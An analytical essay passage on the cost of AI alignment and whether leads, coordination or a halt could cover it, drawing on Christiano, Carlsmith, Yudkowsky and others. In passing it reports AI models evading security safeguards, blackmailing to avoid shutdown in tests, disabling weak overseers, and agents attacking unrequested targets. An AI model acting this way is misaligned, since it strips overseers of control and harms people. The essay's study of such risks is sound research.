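If a year is left, a leader that is three months ahead and twice its rival's size can cover a tax of up to 35% when the rival faces a 10% penalty. A six-month lead and a 25% penalty, with the same size advantage, cover 55%, so moderate advantages could together cover a 50% tax that none of them could cover alone. But a twelve-month lead, a 50% penalty and ten times the rival's size cover only 82%. With that penalty and size, the leader would need to be about 30 months ahead to cover a 90% tax.

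These results probably overstate how much the advantages could cover. A developer is often ahead because it is larger, so counting both its lead and its scale partly counts the same advantage twice. A lead also helps only until the race ends, while a recurring tax continues. In the example that covers 55%, the penalty and scale cover about 33% without the lead. A leader with a 50% tax would therefore start to lose ground after finishing, unless it had found a method with a lower tax or gained a decisive strategic advantage.

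### How coordination affects a lead

A developer in the lead can slow down without falling behind, which Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls "burning a lead". This requires no agreement with other developers, but the leader gains only as much time as it is ahead, which may not be much if everyone is racing. Coordination could provide more time while keeping every developer in its current position, but Carlsmith thinks that in practice the leader could easily lose some or all of its lead.

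Deciding when development can safely continue is difficult. Within a country, a regulator can examine a company's methods and keep them secret from its competitors. No neutral body could do this between the United States and China, and each side would expect inspectors to pass its methods to the other's secret projects. The leading side might have to choose between halting with no way to resume and accepting an agreement that reveals its best ideas to the other.

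*AI 2040*, the plan by Kokotajlo and others, would have the leader deliberately give up its lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander calls the joint regime with China the plan's linchpin. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan would ban rapid, automated AI research and make the work of frontier training centres public. Companies in several countries could reach similar capabilities, and if the deal failed, each side could destroy computing power the other had built under it. A leader doesn't need its lead while the deal holds, but if the deal collapsed, it would have no lead and its rivals would face no penalty. Letting each side destroy the other's new chips is meant to make that outcome less dangerous.

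Cooperation would give a leading AI company much more time for safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, expects a leading company acting alone to have 2 to 9 months. Help from the American government could extend this to 1 to 3 years, and strong international cooperation to about 10 years. For a leader with a year of work left, these periods would cover taxes of 14–43%, 50–75% and 91% respectively, so only international cooperation would be enough for the 90% case. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% with the most political will to 75% with the least.

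A company can also use its lead to do research that makes the lead unnecessary. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead. If the company finds a way to align AI that takes few extra resources, it can give the method to its rivals and expect them to use it. If the method takes many extra resources, rivals in a hurry will refuse it, and the company will have to outrace them, sabotage them or get governments to restrain them. Greenblatt and Larsen still think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, because the company has so little time.

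### Defection and concentration

A large gap makes coordination more necessary and harder to maintain. A participant that secretly abandons alignment raises its output by 11% under a 10% tax and by 900% under a 90% tax. Outsiders would need about 47% of all resources to match the participants' combined output under the 10% tax, but only 9% under the 90% tax.

But a large gap may also make restraint more attractive. If the gap is large because alignment is hard, systems built without it are probably more dangerous too. Carlsmith imagines a country that faces a 50% chance of extinction if it rushes to build superintelligence, 60% if its rival does so first, and 10% if neither rushes. If its rival is patient, the country does better by being patient too, as long as it values a shared world order at least 56% as much as one it leads. Assurance that its rival will be patient would then matter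 more to it than the threat of punishment. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary, however, would rush whatever its rival did.

Enforcement also has to keep up with improving algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could therefore catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

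Those times assume that algorithms improve as fast during a pause as before it. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on a lot of computing power. If a secret project could make only the other 10% of that progress, a tenfold disadvantage would last about 22 years. Another commenter feared that researchers would discover and publish a method that needed only modest hardware, which would defeat limits on large data centres. How long a penalty based on chips would last depends largely on which commenter is right.

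Economies of scale could make enforcement easier by leaving fewer developers to watch. If each developer keeps an agreement with 95% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all keep it is 77% with five developers but only 8% with fifty. A single worldwide project would be the easiest to check, but whoever controlled it would have extraordinary power.

This is the main way Carlsmith worries restraint could do more harm than good. A national AI regulator could avoid owning the systems it approves, just as an aviation regulator can approve aircraft without building any. But internationally, the country or coalition strong enough to enforce the rules would probably also control the most capable AI. The *AI 2040* plan aims to prevent this by keeping several companies at a similar level, but that leaves more developers to monitor.

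### Christiano's threshold argument

In his Arbital essay, Christiano uses the limits of coordination to decide how efficient researchers should try to make aligned AI. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Society has a good chance of handling a 10% efficiency gap.
2. Society is unlikely to handle a tenfold gap.
3. The value of a technical improvement depends mostly on how much it raises the chance that society can handle the remaining gap.
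4. Raising aligned systems from 10% to 90% efficiency is therefore worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and researchers don't need to focus on reaching 100%.

There is fairly good evidence that society could handle a 10% gap between aligned and unaligned AI, but it hasn't yet set up the means to do so. Governments have imposed costs of this kind before. American clean-air rules, for example, reduced productivity by 4.8% at heavily polluting plants. A six-week lead or an 11% rise in outsiders' costs also seems achievable. But the White House Accord imposes no fine on careless developers, and Leike thought a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive for a commercial language model.

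The second premise is more convincing over decades than over a few years. AI may be easier to restrict than the nuclear weapons Christiano compares it with, because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years by controlling computing power. He repeats a comparison with the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. Society might therefore handle a tenfold gap long enough for researchers to shrink it, even if it could not handle one indefinitely.

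Hypothetical probabilities help test the third premise. Suppose society has a 1% chance of handling the gap when aligned systems are 1% efficient, a 10% chance when they are 10% efficient and a 70% chance when they are 90% efficient. Going from 1% to 10% efficiency then adds 9 percentage points to the chance of success, and going from 10% to 90% adds 60, as Christiano's conclusion requires. Researchers may still have to reach 10% before reaching 90%, so the early work isn't wasted.

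Christiano's advice about the last tenth is weaker. If society has a 70% chance of handling a 10% gap, removing the gap could add up to 30 percentage points to the chance of success. The gain is small only if "a good chance" means near certainty, such as 95%, where it could be at most 5 points. He could still be right to stop at 90% if the last tenth were extremely hard to achieve, but he does not argue that it would be.

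Perfect technical efficiency might also leave some disadvantages. Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* points out that some agents may not care what their successors value. They would save the resources that a more careful agent uses to keep its values from drifting. Better alignment methods could reduce the resources needed, but an agent that skipped this work would still have an advantage, so closing the technical gap would probably add less than the full 30 points.

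A much less efficient system could be enough in a very fast takeoff, which Christiano treats as an exception. A three-month lead covers a tax of about 93% if the unaligned route takes one week, compared with 20% if it takes a year.

This exception depends on the leader keeping its three-month lead until the takeoff starts. The leader would also have to use its advantage to secure control, and Christiano doubts that world takeover by an early project is feasible or desirable. If the takeoff lasts a year, his original order of priorities still applies.

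### Yudkowsky and the case for a halt

The disagreement with Yudkowsky is larger than his figure for extra time suggests. He expected a project of a few years to take at least 50% longer if done carefully, which is a tax of about 33%. A leader that could reach its goal in a year without the extra care would need to be six months ahead. The combined advantages could plausibly cover a tax of this size. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* expresses a similar view but calls for more than a year's lead, held by a highly safety-conscious group with enough secrecy to keep it.

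But Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also doubt that anyone can align a superintelligence with the understanding people now have. If they are right, no lead is long enough, because the careful project never finishes. In its 2024 strategy, which Carlsmith quotes, MIRI says it thinks people should stop attempting technical alignment and first enhance human intelligence. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares favour an international halt over a plan to cover the tax.

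Carlsmith agrees that alignment may be very hard but thinks a halt long enough for this strategy would probably fail. Biological enhancement would take more than a decade, including the time the enhanced people would need to do the research. He would rather use a few years of restraint to make AI systems that can safely do alignment research. AI Futures Project is less dismissive of a long halt. Its *AI 2040* plan includes one as an alternative, called Plan S, and says it might even be better than the main plan.

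Delay also carries risks. Carlsmith estimates that the average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that the annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, the nine-year delay in the 90% case would have to lower the risk from AI by about 7 percentage points to benefit people now alive, or by about 1 point to improve humanity's chance of survival. A halt would easily meet both thresholds if it made alignment succeed, but not if the extra years produced no progress.

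Yudkowsky and Soares would have reason to change their minds if researchers could predict how alignment methods would fail on more capable systems, and the methods then worked on systems whose results people could no longer check. Good behaviour by systems that people can still supervise would not be enough. Christiano would have reason to move towards their view if several years of well-funded work failed to reduce the cost of supervising stronger systems.

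### Alfour and the value of spending more

Gabriel Alfour, of the AI safety company Conjecture, also doubted that money and time would be enough. In a written discussion in December 2022, Christiano predicted that AI labs would devote 5–50% of their total investment to alignment, depending on how serious the risk looked. Alfour expected 1–5%. If this work did nothing for capabilities, the share spent on it would be the alignment tax.

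Christiano also expected that concern about risk would delay AI by 3 to 6 months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by 1 to 2 years in his median case of serious danger. If a year of work remained, those delays would cover alignment taxes of 20–33% and 50–67%, respectively. He thought institutions would struggle to delay AI any longer.

Alfour was more concerned that the spending would not work. He thought researchers would struggle to tell good alignment work from bad, and that methods tested in a laboratory would fail once systems had tools and could store information outside their own networks. An AI that was aligned by itself might become part of a larger, unaligned system. Christiano replied that researchers could test for many such failures in advance, and that AI supervisors would improve along with the systems they supervised.

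Christiano and Alfour also disagreed about what would persuade a lab to slow down. Christiano thought an experiment could do so if it showed an AI behaving well until it was clever enough to disable a weak overseer, and if other tests suggested that a real AI coup was possible. Alfour expected companies to dismiss laboratory results as irrelevant to their products. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed training after one of its internal models got around security safeguards, which partly supports Christiano. But Anthropic's six-week delay is well short of even his lower estimate.

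Alfour should become more optimistic if alignment methods keep working when developers connect systems to new tools and to one another. Christiano should become less optimistic if labs see convincing evidence of deception and don't slow down, or if they spend heavily and the same failures keep recurring.

### Difficulty and competence

Carlsmith separates how hard alignment is, which is fixed by nature, from how well civilisation responds, which people control. The difficulty includes how much competitiveness an AI loses if its reasoning has to stay readable. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* summarises the main parts of the response as better safety techniques, accurate evaluation of risk and restraint in development.

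For this reason, Christiano's thresholds can be too optimistic or too pessimistic even if everyone agrees on the size of the tax. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tax will be 2%, a 40% chance of 10%, a 20% chance of 50% and a 10% chance of 90%. If civilisation's chances of covering these taxes are 95%, 80%, 30% and 5% respectively, its overall chance is 67%. Raising its chance in the 50% case by 20 percentage points adds 4 points overall, while the same improvement in the 90% case adds only 2. Preparing only for the worst case may therefore achieve less, unless that case is likely.

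Carlsmith's categories don't fit Christiano's efficiency gap exactly. Nature determines which methods can work and how efficient they can be, but researchers still have to find them. A 90% tax might mean that no more efficient method exists, or that nobody has looked for one long enough. Restraint is much more valuable if researchers just need more time to look.

Carlsmith doesn't defend a fixed threshold, and says new evidence about alignment or the wider situation could make particular forms of restraint unwise on balance. Signs that a pause was mainly concentrating power, or that the risk from AI had stopped falling, would count against continuing it. Reliable international inspection that didn't expose secret methods would make him more confident that the advantages could offset a large alignment tax.

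### Expecting the tax to stay near zero

Some researchers now think alignment will be much easier than they once feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

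One of their reasons is that language models learn a good deal about human values from the text they train on. Another is that new models have improved gradually enough for developers to fix problems in one version before building the next. Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail many times and still recover, partly because no single new model will bring a decisive strategic advantage.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes in *Alignment is not solved* how a modest amount of extra training data almost entirely stopped models in tests from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, to avoid being shut down. He also says it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart. If so, alignment takes away very little of a current model's ability, but a careless developer could also leave it out without losing much.

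Leike doesn't think this settles the question for stronger systems. His team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and people can still read and understand what current models produce. He hopes to build an AI that does alignment research as well as people do and have it solve the remaining problems. A reader objected that copies of similar models would make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them.

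In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger likewise considers most current models pretty well aligned. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to bring its risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. An alignment tax that is near zero at today's level of safety could be much higher at the level Russell describes.

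The optimists should revise their view if simple training stops working as systems surpass their overseers, or if the resources needed to check AI research grow faster than the research improves. Garriga-Alonso's argument would also fail if a single mistake could not be reversed. He and Dalrymple reached their conclusions before September 2026, when Amodei reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. That incident was recoverable, as Garriga-Alonso's argument implies, but it makes a near-zero tax look less likely for systems that act in large groups. People who expect a heavy tax should lower their estimates if developers prevent such behaviour in much more capable systems with a tax of 1% or 2%.
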